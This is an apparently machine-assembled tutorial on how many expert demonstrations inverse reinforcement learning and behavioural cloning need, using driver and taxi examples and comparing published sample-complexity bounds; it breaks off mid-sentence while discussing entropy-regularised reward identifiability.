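# Sample Complexity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning: How Many Demonstrations Are Needed and What They Cost

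## Learning a reward from demonstrations, and what counts as a sample

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a reward function from recorded behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function, a rule that scores each action in each situation, and an algorithm searches for behaviour with a high total score. In the inverse problem, a program receives recordings of an expert carrying out a task and looks for a reward function that would explain them. The expert may be a person or an existing control system. Stuart Russell introduced the problem in 1998. In a well-known early use, researchers inferred an expert helicopter operator's preferences over 24 features and used the inferred reward to train a remote-controlled helicopter in advanced manoeuvres (Arora and Doshi, *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, 2021).

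Learning a reward from demonstrations is attractive because people can often show what they want more easily than they can write it as a formula. But experts' time is expensive, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say a central question is how many recorded runs it takes "to imitate the expert well in a given metric". The answer depends heavily on the metric, and also on what counts as a sample.

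### A driver on a grid

Suppose a driver regularly crosses a town of 100 road junctions, arranged in a 10-by-10 grid, from the south-west corner to the north-east corner. An analyst has recordings of the trips and knows the map, the toll roads and the usual traffic, but not how the driver weighs distance, tolls and traffic against one another. *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) studies a real version of this problem, in which sensors on a street network record the locations a driver passes between an origin and a destination, and the driver's criteria (distance, time or something else) are unknown.

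The usual model of such a task is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and a reward function. Here the states are the junctions, so S = 100, and the actions are the four compass directions, so A = 4. The transition probabilities give the chance of arriving at each junction after each action. If a turn east fails one time in twenty because of a closed road, the driver reaches the next junction with probability 0.95 and stays put with probability 0.05. "Markov" means these probabilities depend only on the current junction and the chosen direction, not on the route so far.

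The reward function assigns a number to each junction and direction. With no further assumption it has 100 × 4 = 400 unknown values. Most early methods assume something simpler, a weighted sum of known features:

R(s, a) = −(w₁ × distance + w₂ × toll + w₃ × traffic)

The distance feature is 1 for every block, the toll feature is 1 on toll roads and 0 elsewhere, and the traffic feature is 1 on congested roads and 0 elsewhere. These d = 3 features reduce the unknowns to three weights.

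A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory, or demonstration, is one recorded run: the starting junction, the direction taken, the next junction, and so on for up to H moves. Let H be 20 here. The value of a policy π is the total reward it earns on average,

V(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. At γ = 0.9 a toll ten moves ahead counts for about 0.35 of a toll due now; at γ = 1 the two count the same. An optimal policy is one with the highest possible value, and the classical form of inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the expert follows one.

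Behavioural cloning skips the reward and copies the driver's turns by supervised learning. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches with an example much like this one. A program that has learned to turn right at a particular junction has no guidance at a junction the expert never visited, but one that has learned that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs can still plan a route there. This is the main reason to learn the reward, and why a small set of demonstrations might be more useful than one would expect.

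### The common loop

Most methods follow the template that Arora and Doshi set out in their survey. They start with a guess at the reward and solve the Markov decision process under that guess to get a policy. They then compare the policy's behaviour with the demonstrations, adjust the reward to reduce the difference, and repeat until the difference is small enough.

To illustrate each step with the driving example, suppose only two routes are serious candidates, roads are always open, and γ = 1. The central route has 18 blocks, two of them tolled and three congested. The outer route has 20 blocks, none tolled and three congested. Every recording shows the outer route.

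Suppose the first guess puts a weight of 1 on distance, 0.5 on tolls and 1 on traffic. The central route then has a total penalty of 18 + 1 + 3 = 22 and the outer route has 20 + 3 = 23, so the solution under this guess takes the central route. It passes two tolls per trip, while the recorded trips pass none. The next guess therefore raises the toll weight, say to 1.5. The central route's penalty rises to 24 and the outer route's stays at 23, so the solution matches the recordings and the loop stops. Any toll weight above 1 would also have produced a match, because the demonstrations alone do not determine the reward.

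Methods differ mostly in how they compare the learned behavior with the demonstrations and adjust the reward. Some compare feature expectations, the average discounted total of each feature along a policy's trajectories, while others look for the reward that makes the recorded trajectories most probable. Nearly all must solve a full planning problem on every pass, which takes most of the running time.

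### Two meanings of sample complexity

The term "sample complexity" has two uses in this literature. Arora and Doshi use it for the number of trajectories in the input, so an analyst with 50 recorded trips has a sample complexity of 50, regardless of what reward the algorithm learns from them.

In learning theory, sample complexity is the number of samples that guarantees an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. It depends on the method and the problem, and one can calculate it before recording any data. It is given as an upper bound (this many samples suffice for a particular method) or a lower bound (no method can meet the guarantee with fewer in the worst case).

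A small calculation shows the second sense at work. Suppose the analyst wants only the average share of toll roads in the driver's trips. Each trip gives a share between 0 and 1, and the trips are independent. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded quantities, says that the average over N trips misses the true value by ε or more with probability at most 2exp(−2Nε²). Setting that equal to δ gives

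N = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of 0.1 with 95% confidence, 185 trips suffice. For an error of 0.05 the figure is 738, because halving the error multiplies the number by four. The number of junctions appears nowhere in the formula. A share of toll roads is a long way short of a reward function, though, and the count can change completely with the quantity that ε measures. The literature has at least four targets:

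- The expert's performance: under the driver's true reward, the learned policy should earn a total within ε of the driver's own, whether or not it takes the same roads.
- The expert's distribution of trajectories: the learned policy should produce each possible trip about as often as the driver does.
- The feasible reward set, which contains all reward functions under which the driver's behaviour is optimal: every reward in the estimated set should lie close to some reward in the true set, and the reverse.
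- The reward's parameters: the three estimated weights should be close to the driver's actual weights.

A method can succeed on one target and fail on another. In the worked example, toll weights of 1.5 and 40 lead to the same route. If the driver's true weight is 1.5, a method that returns 40 matches the driver's performance exactly but gets the parameter badly wrong.

### Units of counting

Two bounds with the same target may still count different things as samples. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use the most natural unit, the whole trajectory, so their n is the number of independent runs by the expert. Another unit is the state-action pair, which here is a junction and the direction taken there. Gammelli and colleagues allow a data set to take either form. Fifty trips of 20 moves each make 50 trajectories or 1,000 pairs, but counting pairs overstates the amount of independent data because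 moves within a trip depend on one another. Once the driver takes the outer route, for example, most of the following moves are predictable. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) accounts for this dependence in its guarantees by modelling the demonstrations as a Markov chain, a sequence in which each step depends on the one before.

Much of the theory counts calls to a generative model instead. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) defines this as an oracle that can be queried at any state. Given a state, it returns an action drawn from the expert's policy; given a state and an action, it returns a sampled next state. The paper contrasts this oracle with a forward model, which only allows runs that begin at the normal starting point and follow some policy. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*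 (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023) assumes the stronger access, with the learner able to query both the environment and the expert anywhere.

In the driver example, a call to the generative model would mean naming any of the 100 junctions and learning which way the driver would turn there. Recorded trips are weaker evidence. If the driver never goes near the north-west corner, a thousand more recordings will contain nothing about it, whereas one call would provide information about a junction there. So there is no fixed ratio for converting a bound on calls into a number of trips.

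The last distinction is between samples of the expert and samples of the environment. A learner that does not know where the roads lead can find out by driving around, with no expert present. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Li, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) tabulates known results with a separate column for each kind of sample. One of the methods listed is MB-TAIL, which is for small problems whose expert always takes the same action in the same state. With the total reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it requires on the order of √H × S/ε expert trajectories and H × S² × A/ε² rounds of interaction with the environment. For the driving grid with ε = 0.1, that is about 4,500 trips by the driver and 80 million rounds by the learner. Both formulas leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so neither figure predicts the actual number needed.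 But the two are so far apart that quoting the larger one as "the number of samples" would greatly overstate how long the driver has to be recorded.

The main bounds of Lazzati and colleagues also need careful reading, because they concern the samples needed to estimate the transition probabilities, not the number of demonstrations. Collecting these samples is not always easier than collecting demonstrations. Lazzati and colleagues point out that free exploration may be impossible where safety matters, as with a real helicopter or a car in traffic. In a simulator, it may take almost no effort.

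### Why larger problems might need more data

Arora and Doshi argue briefly that sample complexity grows with the size of the problem. A larger problem has more states, so it takes more recorded runs to maintain what they call "the required level of coverage", meaning how much of the relevant state space the demonstrations visit, and how often. For example, a direct trip from corner to corner passes 19 of the 100 junctions on the 10-by-10 grid, but 39 of 400 on a 20-by-20 grid, which is about half the share.

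The argument seems right, but it depends on how much coverage a method requires, which Arora and Doshi do not specify. Elsewhere in the survey, they describe two algorithms by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng, max-margin and projection, which try to match the expert's feature expectations. The sample complexity of these algorithms depends on the number of features, not the number of states. The 20-by-20 town has four times as many junctions as the original, but the driver still cares about three things. Whether a larger map requires more data therefore depends on the target and on what the analyst is willing to assume about the reward.

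Arora and Doshi could not settle the matter in their survey because they found very few methods with any analysis of sample or time complexity. They wrote that until about 2020, only two of the foundational methods, projection and a game-based relative called MWAL, had a sample analysis. Both analyses used Hoeffding's inequality to relate the error in the estimated feature expectations to the number of demonstrations. Most other papers relied on experiments, and the early ones mostly used grids of fewer than a hundred states with four actions, slightly smaller than the driver's town.

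That finding is now out of date. In 2023 Metelli and colleagues proved the first minimax lower bound for estimating the feasible reward set, meaning a number of samples below which every method fails on some problem. Later work covers large state spaces, imperfect experts, and rewards that must still work when the environment changes. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) addresses the last of these problems. It gives guarantees for a method that chooses the environments in which to record the expert, with the aim of needing fewer demonstrations.

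### Data, computation and quality

Arora and Doshi discuss the need for more trajectories under the same heading as the growing running time of each iteration, but these are separate claims. One is that a larger problem takes more demonstrations for the same guarantee, and the other is that a larger problem, or perhaps a larger set of demonstrations, takes more computation, possibly more than is feasible. A method could need only 200 trips and still be impractical to run on a map of a whole country, because it has to plan routes across that map repeatedly. A bound on the number of demonstrations may rest on the assumption that the planning can be done.

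A third claim, about quality, is that adding trajectories can make the learned reward or policy worse. This does not follow from the other two, because every extra trip could still help even if learning needs a great many trips or the computation is slow. The extra trips do harm only if something else goes wrong. For example, they might come from days when the driver was lost, or from a second driver who did not mind paying tolls.

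## How many trajectories suffice to perform as well as the expert

Performing as well as the expert is the easiest of the four targets to quantify, because a learner can do it without finding the expert's reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004) showed how in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and researchers still compare later results with that paper's bound on the number of trajectories.

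### Matching feature expectations

Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, R(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features of state s and w lists their weights. Each feature lies between 0 and 1. Weights may be negative, as the driver's would be, but their absolute values add up to at most 1. In symbols, the feature expectations of a policy π are

μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ]

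The feature expectations μ(π) of a policy π are d numbers, one average discounted total for each feature. Because the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the value of the policy is the sum of its feature expectations with the same weights, V(π) = w·μ(π).

With γ = 1, the driver's outer route has feature expectations (20, 0, 3), for 20 blocks, no tolls and three congested roads. Suppose a learned policy averages (20, 0.1, 3.2). Its total reward then differs from the driver's by at most 0.1 times the size of the toll weight plus 0.2 times the size of the traffic weight. That cannot exceed 0.2, whatever the weights are. In general, if μ_E stands for the expert's feature expectations, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

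|V(π) − V(π_E)| = |w·(μ(π) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w‖₂ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖₂ ≤ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖₂

where ‖·‖₂ is ordinary Euclidean length. A policy within ε of the expert in feature expectations is therefore within ε of the expert in performance, under every reward that the features can express. The true reward is one of these, so nobody has to identify it.

### The algorithm, step by step

The algorithm takes the transition probabilities, the features and an estimate of μ_E, which is just the average of the discounted feature totals over the N recorded trajectories. It then proceeds as follows:

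1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, of Euclidean length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin t.
3. If t is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, solve the Markov decision process with those weights as the reward.
5. Compute the feature expectations of the resulting policy, add it to the list and return to step 2.

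Suppose that, in the town with two candidate routes, the first policy takes the central route, with feature expectations (18, 2, 3). The expert's feature expectations differ from these by (2, −2, 0), so step 2 returns weights that reward distance and penalise tolls equally. The best route under these weights is the outer one, which the expert also takes, so the margin falls to zero and the algorithm stops. It has matched the expert's behaviour even though the reward is wrong, since the driver presumably doesn't enjoy driving extra blocks.

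When the algorithm stops, there are no permitted weights under which the expert beats every policy on the list by more than ε. So at least one policy performs within ε of the expert under the true reward, but the analyst does not know which. Abbeel and Ng suggest that a person can inspect the policies (at most d + 1 of them, after some pruning) and choose one. Alternatively, the program can draw one policy at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the resulting mixture's feature expectations as close as possible to the expert's. They also give a simpler "projection" version of the algorithm, which replaces the optimisation in step 2 with a geometric formula and has the same guarantee.

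### From Hoeffding's inequality to a number

The algorithm uses the demonstrations only to estimate μ_E, so the number of trajectories needed depends on how quickly an average converges. A single feature's discounted total lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ). Multiplied by (1−γ), it lies between 0 and 1, like the share of toll roads in the earlier calculation, so by Hoeffding's inequality the probability of an error above τ is again at most 2exp(−2Nτ²). By the union bound, the probability that at least one of the d features has an error above τ is at most the sum of their separate bounds, 2d·exp(−2Nτ²).

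Abbeel and Ng split the permitted loss in two, with ε/2 for sampling error and ε/2 for stopping the loop early. The estimate therefore has to lie within a Euclidean distance of ε/2 from the truth. If each of d coordinates is off by x, the distance is √d·x, so each coordinate has to be accurate to ε/(2√d), which means τ = ε(1−γ)/(2√d). Setting the failure probability equal to δ and solving for N gives their bound:

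N ≥ 2d/(ε(1−γ))² · ln(2d/δ)

The factor d in front comes from squaring that √d. The quantity ε(1−γ) is the permitted loss as a fraction of 1/(1−γ), the largest total reward any policy could earn. For 64 features, a permitted loss of a tenth of that maximum, and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 100,000 trajectories.

In 2007 Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, recast the problem as a game. One player chooses a policy, and an opponent chooses the weights that make the policy look as bad as possible next to the expert. Their algorithm, MWAL, repeatedly shifts weight towards the features on which the current policy does worst. Its bound is

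N ≥ 2/(ε′(1−γ))² · ln(2d/δ), with ε′ ≤ (ε − approximation errors)/3

The factor d disappears because Syed and Schapire's analysis does not use Euclidean distance. They take the weights to be non-negative with a sum of 1, so the error in a policy's value is a weighted average of the errors in its feature expectations. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so it is enough for every coordinate to be accurate to ε′, however many there are. But the division by three is squared, which multiplies the number of trajectories by nine. With no approximation errors, the same 64-feature problem needs about 14,000 trajectories.

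The ratio of the two bounds is d/9, so for short feature lists the older one is smaller. For a permitted loss of a tenth and 95% confidence:

| Features (d) | Abbeel and Ng | Syed and Schapire |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,900 | 8,600 |
| 9 | 10,600 | 10,600 |
| 64 | 100,000 | 14,100 |
| 1,000 | 2,100,000 | 19,100 |

*Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2022) applies both formulas to small grids with four features, using a stricter measure of loss. The 2004 formula gives 1,624,056 trajectories and the 2007 formula gives 3,654,126, which is 9/4 as many, as expected. The difference seems to come from the proofs rather than the algorithms. Syed and Schapire say they believe their count also holds for the projection algorithm, citing a personal communication from Abbeel.

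The weights must be non-negative, but an analyst who does not know whether a feature is good or bad can list it twice, once with its sign reversed. Doing this for all 64 features and adding one fixed at zero gives 129 features, which raises the count only to about 15,400.

If the analyst knows the signs, MWAL can outperform the expert. Syed and Schapire tested this in a driving simulator with features for speed, collisions and leaving the road. One demonstrator drove slowly, hit 2.23 cars per second and left the road constantly. The projection algorithm reproduced all of this, while MWAL drove at medium speed, stayed on the road and had no collisions. With no demonstrations, MWAL drove as fast as it could without risking a collision. Knowing which features are good can thus replace some of the demonstrations, and in this toy simulator it replaced all of them.

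### Why experiments need far fewer

Both formulas give a number of trajectories that suffices in the worst case, but they are poor predictors of how many a given problem needs, as Abbeel and Ng's main experiment shows.

Abbeel and Ng used grids of 128 by 128 cells, with four directions of movement and a 30% chance that a move fails and goes in a random direction. They divided each grid into 64 square regions, with one feature per region. Each region had a 10% chance of carrying a positive reward, and the discount factor was 0.99. The expert followed an optimal policy. The plot shows performance as a fraction of the expert's, averaged over 20 grids, against the number of trajectories, from 1 to 100,000 on a logarithmic scale. The upper end of that range is about what the bound requires for a permitted loss of a tenth. The algorithm came close to the expert's performance with what they describe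 as only a few trajectories, and with fewer still when they specified which regions carried rewards.

The rival methods needed far more trajectories. One copied the expert's action in any cell the expert had visited and moved at random elsewhere, which works badly until the trajectories cover much of the grid's 16,384 cells. Two others learned a single rule for each region and beat cell-by-cell copying at first, but they never reached the expert's level because the best direction varies within a region.

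Part of the gap between the bound and the curve comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which allows each of the 64 totals to vary between 0 and 1 independently. In this grid the agent is in one region at a time, so the 64 scaled totals always add up to 1 and cannot vary independently. A short variance calculation using this constraint shows that the root-mean-square Euclidean error is at most 1/√N. About 400 trajectories reduce it to 0.05, the accuracy the proof requires, although this is a typical error and not a 95% guarantee. Good performance also doesn't require matching all the feature expectations. Only six or so regions in a typical grid carry any reward, and a policy that heads for the right ones will do well even if it visits the others in different proportions from the expert.

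The experiment favors the method in two ways, though. The score is that of the best policy on the algorithm's list, and an analyst who did not know the true reward could not identify that policy with certainty. The algorithm also had the exact transition probabilities, which the copying methods did not use.

Abbeel and Ng's driving test used even less data. One of them drove in a highway simulator for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm learned each style from that single trajectory of 1,200 time steps. In the "nasty" style, where the goal was to hit as many cars as possible, the collision feature averaged 0.117 for the demonstrator and 0.133 for the learned policy. Lane use matched less closely, with the demonstrator in the right lane 47% of the time and the learned policy 58%. The result is encouraging but hard to quantify, because they chose each policy by inspection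 and had no true reward to score it against.

Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measured the looseness of Syed and Schapire's bound more directly. On 200 random 9-by-9 grids with eight features, they used Syed and Schapire's formula to calculate the loss it guarantees for a given number of demonstrations. The guarantee was a loss of at most 142.59 with one demonstration and 47.53 with nine. No policy in these grids can lose more than 10, so neither bound is informative. Brown and Niekum's own method, which weighs candidate rewards by how well they explain the demonstrations, gave a bound of 0.94 from one demonstration. The older formula needs 23,146 demonstrations to give the same bound. However, Syed and Schapire's bound holds for every reward the features can express, while Brown and Niekum's relies on a model of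 how the demonstrator chooses actions and, even under that model, leaves a 5% chance of a larger loss.

### Why the number of states is missing

Neither formula contains S because the algorithm uses the demonstrations only to estimate d averages. The accuracy of each estimate depends on the range of the quantity being averaged and the number of independent runs, not on the number of states. The number of states matters when the algorithm plans, but planning uses the known transition probabilities and no demonstrations.

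This depends on three conditions. The goal must be to match the expert's performance, because the algorithm does not search for the true reward, which the demonstrations may not determine. The learner must know the transition probabilities, and someone must supply the right features.

The last condition is the most demanding in practice. Syed and Schapire's bound includes an error term, 2ε_R/(1−γ), where ε_R is the largest gap between the true reward and the best weighted sum of the features. In the 64-feature example, a gap of 0.01 raises the sufficient number of demonstrations from about 14,000 to 22,000. At a gap of 0.05, the error term uses up the permitted loss, so no number of demonstrations is enough.

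An analyst could avoid the gap by giving every state its own feature. For the 128-by-128 grid, Syed and Schapire's formula would then rise only to about 24,000. But the weights must still add up to 1, so the formula no longer covers a reward of 1 in each of a thousand cells. Rescaling such a reward to fit would shrink the permitted error a thousandfold, which would raise the count. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, proved that the dependence on states is unavoidable when rewards can be anything between 0 and 1 at each step. Every method then loses at least on the order of S × H/N on some problem, even with known transitions. For the 10-by-10 town with 20 moves, keeping the loss to a tenth of the maximum would take on the order of 1,000 trips.

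The number of states also matters again if the transitions have to be learned from the demonstrations. Syed and Schapire sketch a method that estimates the transitions for state-action pairs the expert visits often and sends every other pair to an imaginary dead end, which discourages the planner from using pairs with little data. The number of trajectories then grows as S³ × A/ε³, apart from logarithms and smaller terms. For the driver's town, with ε = 0.1, the leading term alone is about 500 million. Few people would collect transition data this way if the learner could explore the streets itself. The MB-TAIL method from the previous section does explore and, according to *Learning Equilibria from Data* (2025), achieves the optimal number of demonstrations for large samples without being given the transitions.

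### Copying the expert directly

Behavioural cloning needs neither transitions nor features, so it is the natural baseline for judging whether inferring a reward reduces the number of demonstrations needed. Rajaraman and colleagues analysed its loss in problems small enough to list every state, with an expert whose policy may change between time steps. If the expert is deterministic, the expected loss is on the order of S × H²/N.

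The factor S comes from states that never appear in the recordings. The copy matches the expert in every recorded state, and the chance of meeting an unrecorded one at any given time step is at most about S/N. The factor H² arises because the first mistake can happen at any of H steps, and it can add up to H to the loss, since a copy that has left the expert's path may never return to it. In the driver's town, a loss of a tenth of the maximum corresponds to roughly 20,000 trips.

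Rajaraman and colleagues also proved that no method can improve on S × H²/N in the worst case without information about the transitions, even if the learner can ask the expert what to do in the states it reaches. With known transitions, they reduced the loss to S × H^1.5/N, which means about 4,500 trips for the town. Their method, Mimic-MD, copies the expert in recorded states and uses the transitions to choose actions in the rest. Knowing the transitions also accounts for a large part of what a reward-based method gains, because the method can use them to plan a way back to familiar roads.

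Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, then showed that the dependence on H is often much milder. They trained the copy with the logarithmic loss, which penalises it for giving low probability to the actions the expert took. For a deterministic expert, with probability at least 1 − δ, the loss in performance is at most

8R · ln(2|Π|/δ)/N

where R is the largest possible total reward and |Π| is the number of candidate policies, one of which must be the expert's. H does not appear. Earlier proofs counted mistakes at each step and charged every one with the rest of the trip. Foster and colleagues instead ask whether the copy departs from the expert anywhere on the trip. A trip with a departure costs at most R, however early it happens and however many others follow.

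If the driver turns the same way at a junction regardless of the time, there are 4¹⁰⁰ candidate policies for the town, and limiting the loss to a tenth of R takes about 11,400 trips. If the rule may differ at each of the 20 moves, the logarithm of |Π| is 20 times larger, which makes the number of trips nearly 20 times larger. This explains the extra factor of H in Rajaraman and colleagues' result, so the two papers do not conflict. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues put the rewards on a common scale and found that longer tasks then needed no more trajectories than shorter ones.

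Later work has mostly studied what happens when the assumptions fail. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that when the expert's policy is not among the candidates, the error of log-loss cloning can grow in proportion to H, even with unlimited data. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can compound exponentially when actions are continuous, such as steering angles, and that longer demonstrations do not help.

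The most direct reply, *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026), shares an author, Adam Block, with the paper it answers. In its model, a random slip replaces each of the expert's actions with probability η, and the learner has to match the expert without the slips. The number of trajectories needed to learn from recordings alone grows like (1−η)^−(H+2), roughly because only a fraction (1−η)^H of H-move recordings contain no slip. At a slip rate of 5%, this factor is about 3 for 20 moves and about 32,000 for 200. A learner that can query the expert in the states it reaches itself needs only polynomially many rounds. Feature matching does not obviously avoid the problem, because the averages it matches include the slips.

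### When inferring a reward saves demonstrations

Feature matching saves the most trajectories over cloning when the reward is simple and the behaviour is complicated. On the 128-by-128 grid, the bound for a loss of a tenth is about 1.8 million trajectories for cloning and 14,000 for feature matching. The comparison is rough because both figures are upper bounds, and one is for discounted problems while the other is for problems of fixed length. But the gap is wide and agrees with the experiment.

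In the driver's small town, the number of trips that suffices depends on the loss ε the analyst will accept. At a loss of 0.1, Abbeel and Ng's feature-matching bound is 2,900 trips and the cloning bound is 11,400. At a loss of 0.01, the feature-matching bound is 287,000 trips and the cloning bound is 114,000. The order reverses because feature-matching bounds grow as 1/ε², while the cloning bound for a deterministic expert grows as 1/ε. However, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* has since proved a faster rate for linear rewards.

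Li and colleagues make the same distinction for adversarial imitation learning, a family of methods that extend Syed and Schapire's game to more general rewards. When the expert's choices are random, the number of demonstrations these methods need grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate rewards, while the number cloning needs grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate policies. If only one reward is possible, the reward-based learner needs no demonstrations. Cloning has the advantage when the expert follows a simple deterministic rule in a very unpredictable environment. If roads close at random, for example, the tolls and delays on a driver's trips vary from day to day, and a reward-based method has to average out that variation, while cloning only needs data on which way the driver turns.

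In experiments, reward-based methods tend to do better than cloning when demonstrations are scarce. *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (2022) reports that they can match the expert from a single trajectory on simulated walking tasks. For a class of problems modelled on such tasks, it proves that the loss of one such method is at most on the order of the smaller of 1 and √(S/N), regardless of the task's length. Li and colleagues compared methods on simulated robots with 64 expert trajectories each. On a one-legged hopper, cloning reached 79% of the expert's reward and their own method reached 96%. On a humanoid, which has far more joints, cloning reached 6% and their method 99%, while two other adversarial methods reached 27% and 34%. But the adversarial methods could also train in the simulator, whereas cloning had only the recordings. Much of this advantage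 would disappear without a simulator, a map or some other way to learn the transitions.

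## Why behaviour does not determine the reward

Feature matching can produce a policy that performs as well as the expert's even with the wrong reward, but an analyst may want the reward itself, to understand the driver or to plan routes in another town. More recordings of the same kind can narrow down the reward but not determine it, because at best they reveal the expert's policy exactly, and many rewards lead to the same policy.

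### The inequalities for an optimal expert

In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out which rewards these are, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They assumed that the expert is optimal and that the analyst knows the transition probabilities and the expert's whole policy π. In the form that Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give for rewards that depend only on the state, π is optimal if and only if, for every action a,

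(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here R is a column of S numbers, one reward per state. P_a is a table whose row for state s gives the probabilities of the next state after action a, and P_π is the same table when the expert chooses the action. I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the expert's value in each state, because it solves V = R + γP_πV. Multiplying those values by P_π gives the average value of the next state if the expert follows its policy, and multiplying by P_a gives the average if it takes action a once and then returns to the policy. The inequality therefore requires that no single departure from the policy leads to a next state with a higher average value.

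If R is zero everywhere, the left-hand side is zero for every action, so the inequalities hold for any policy. Every policy is optimal under this reward because all policies earn the same total. The same is true of any constant reward.

### A taxi driver with two ranks

Suppose a taxi driver waits at one of two ranks, the station or the airport. Each hour the driver either stays or moves to the other rank, and moves always succeed. The discount factor γ is 0.9. Every recording shows the driver moving from the station to the airport and staying there.

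Write R_S and R_A for the hourly rewards at the station and the airport. The driver's value at the airport is R_A/(1 − 0.9) = 10R_A, and at the station it is R_S + 9R_A. At both ranks the inequality requires the airport's value to be at least the station's, which simplifies to

R_A ≥ R_S

The feasible reward set is the half of the plane where this inequality holds. It contains the pairs (R_S, R_A) = (0, 1), (0, 1000), (−5, −4) and (0, 0). Any number of further recordings would give the same inequality. The set is larger if the driver may be slightly suboptimal, a case that Lazzati and colleagues also define. If the driver starts at the station and their total reward may be up to 0.9 below the best possible, R_S may exceed R_A by up to 0.1.

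Amin and Singh regard some of this ambiguity as superficial. Adding a constant to every state's reward, or multiplying all rewards by a positive number, leaves behaviour the same in every environment. They therefore rescale every non-constant reward to run from 0 to 1, so all non-constant rewards in the taxi driver's set become (0, 1). With more states, real ambiguity remains after rescaling. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may value only x, or it may also value a square y and pass through it whenever y lies on a shortest path to x.

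Ng and Russell dealt with the ambiguity by choosing the reward that maximises the margin by which the expert's actions beat the alternatives, minus a penalty on the size of the rewards. For the taxi driver, with rewards limited to between −1 and 1, a penalty weight below 2 gives −1 for the station and 1 for the airport, while a weight above 2 gives zero everywhere. The recordings are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the analyst's choice of penalty weight.

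The ambiguity is worse if the reward can depend on the action too, for instance because moving burns fuel. There are then four unknowns, and the same reasoning gives two inequalities:

0.1·r(station, move) + 0.9·r(airport, stay) ≥ r(station, stay)

1.9·r(airport, stay) ≥ r(airport, move) + 0.9·r(station, move)

### Potential-based shaping

Suppose the driver's true reward is 1 for each hour at the airport and nothing at the station, minus 1 in fuel for each move. The four rewards, in the order station-stay, station-move, airport-stay, airport-move, are then 0, −1, 1 and 0. These satisfy both inequalities, but so do 0, 8, 0 and −10, which would give the driver a bonus of 8 for setting off to the airport and nothing for staying there.

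The second reward comes from the first by potential-based shaping, which Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell introduced in 1999 in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. One picks any number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every transition from s to s′. Over a whole trajectory the additions are

−Φ(s₀) + γΦ(s₁) − γΦ(s₁) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γ²Φ(s₂) + …

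and everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's total shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. In the taxi example the potential is 0 at the station and 10 at the airport, the value of staying there for ever. Shaping replaces the hourly income with a lump sum in advance, which the driver has to repay on leaving.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any change to the reward other than shaping and positive rescaling can make the optimal policy wrong in some environment. In a single known environment, however, many other changes leave the optimal behaviour the same. The reward for staying at the station could fall from 0 to −50 without affecting the driver's choices, because an optimal expert's choices show only that an alternative is worse, not by how much.

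### What a less than perfectly consistent expert reveals

An expert who sometimes takes the second-best action gives away more. The standard model is the entropy-regularised expert, who maximises the total reward plus λ times the entropy of each choice. Entropy is highest when all actions are equally likely, and the temperature λ sets how much randomness the expert accepts. The resulting policy satisfies

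λ log π(a|s) = r(s, a) + γ·E[V(s′)] − V(s)

where V is the expert's value function, including the entropy bonus, and the average is over next states s′. Moving the terms around gives the reward, but only if the analyst knows V, and the recordings do not contain it. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that any function f can take its place. The compatible rewards are exactly

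r(s, a) = f(s) + λ log π(a|s) − γ·E[f(s′)]

with one free number f(s) for each state. Their proof shows that f really is the value function of the reward it produces. If the two differed, the largest difference would have to be no more than γ times itself, which is impossible for γ below 1. Counting unknowns gives the same answer. The reward has S × A unknown values and the policy supplies S × (A − 1) independent probabilities, so S numbers are left over. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* extends the formula to continuous state spaces.

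Suppose new recordings show a driver who chooses the airport 80% of the time from either rank, with λ = 1. Two members of the family are:

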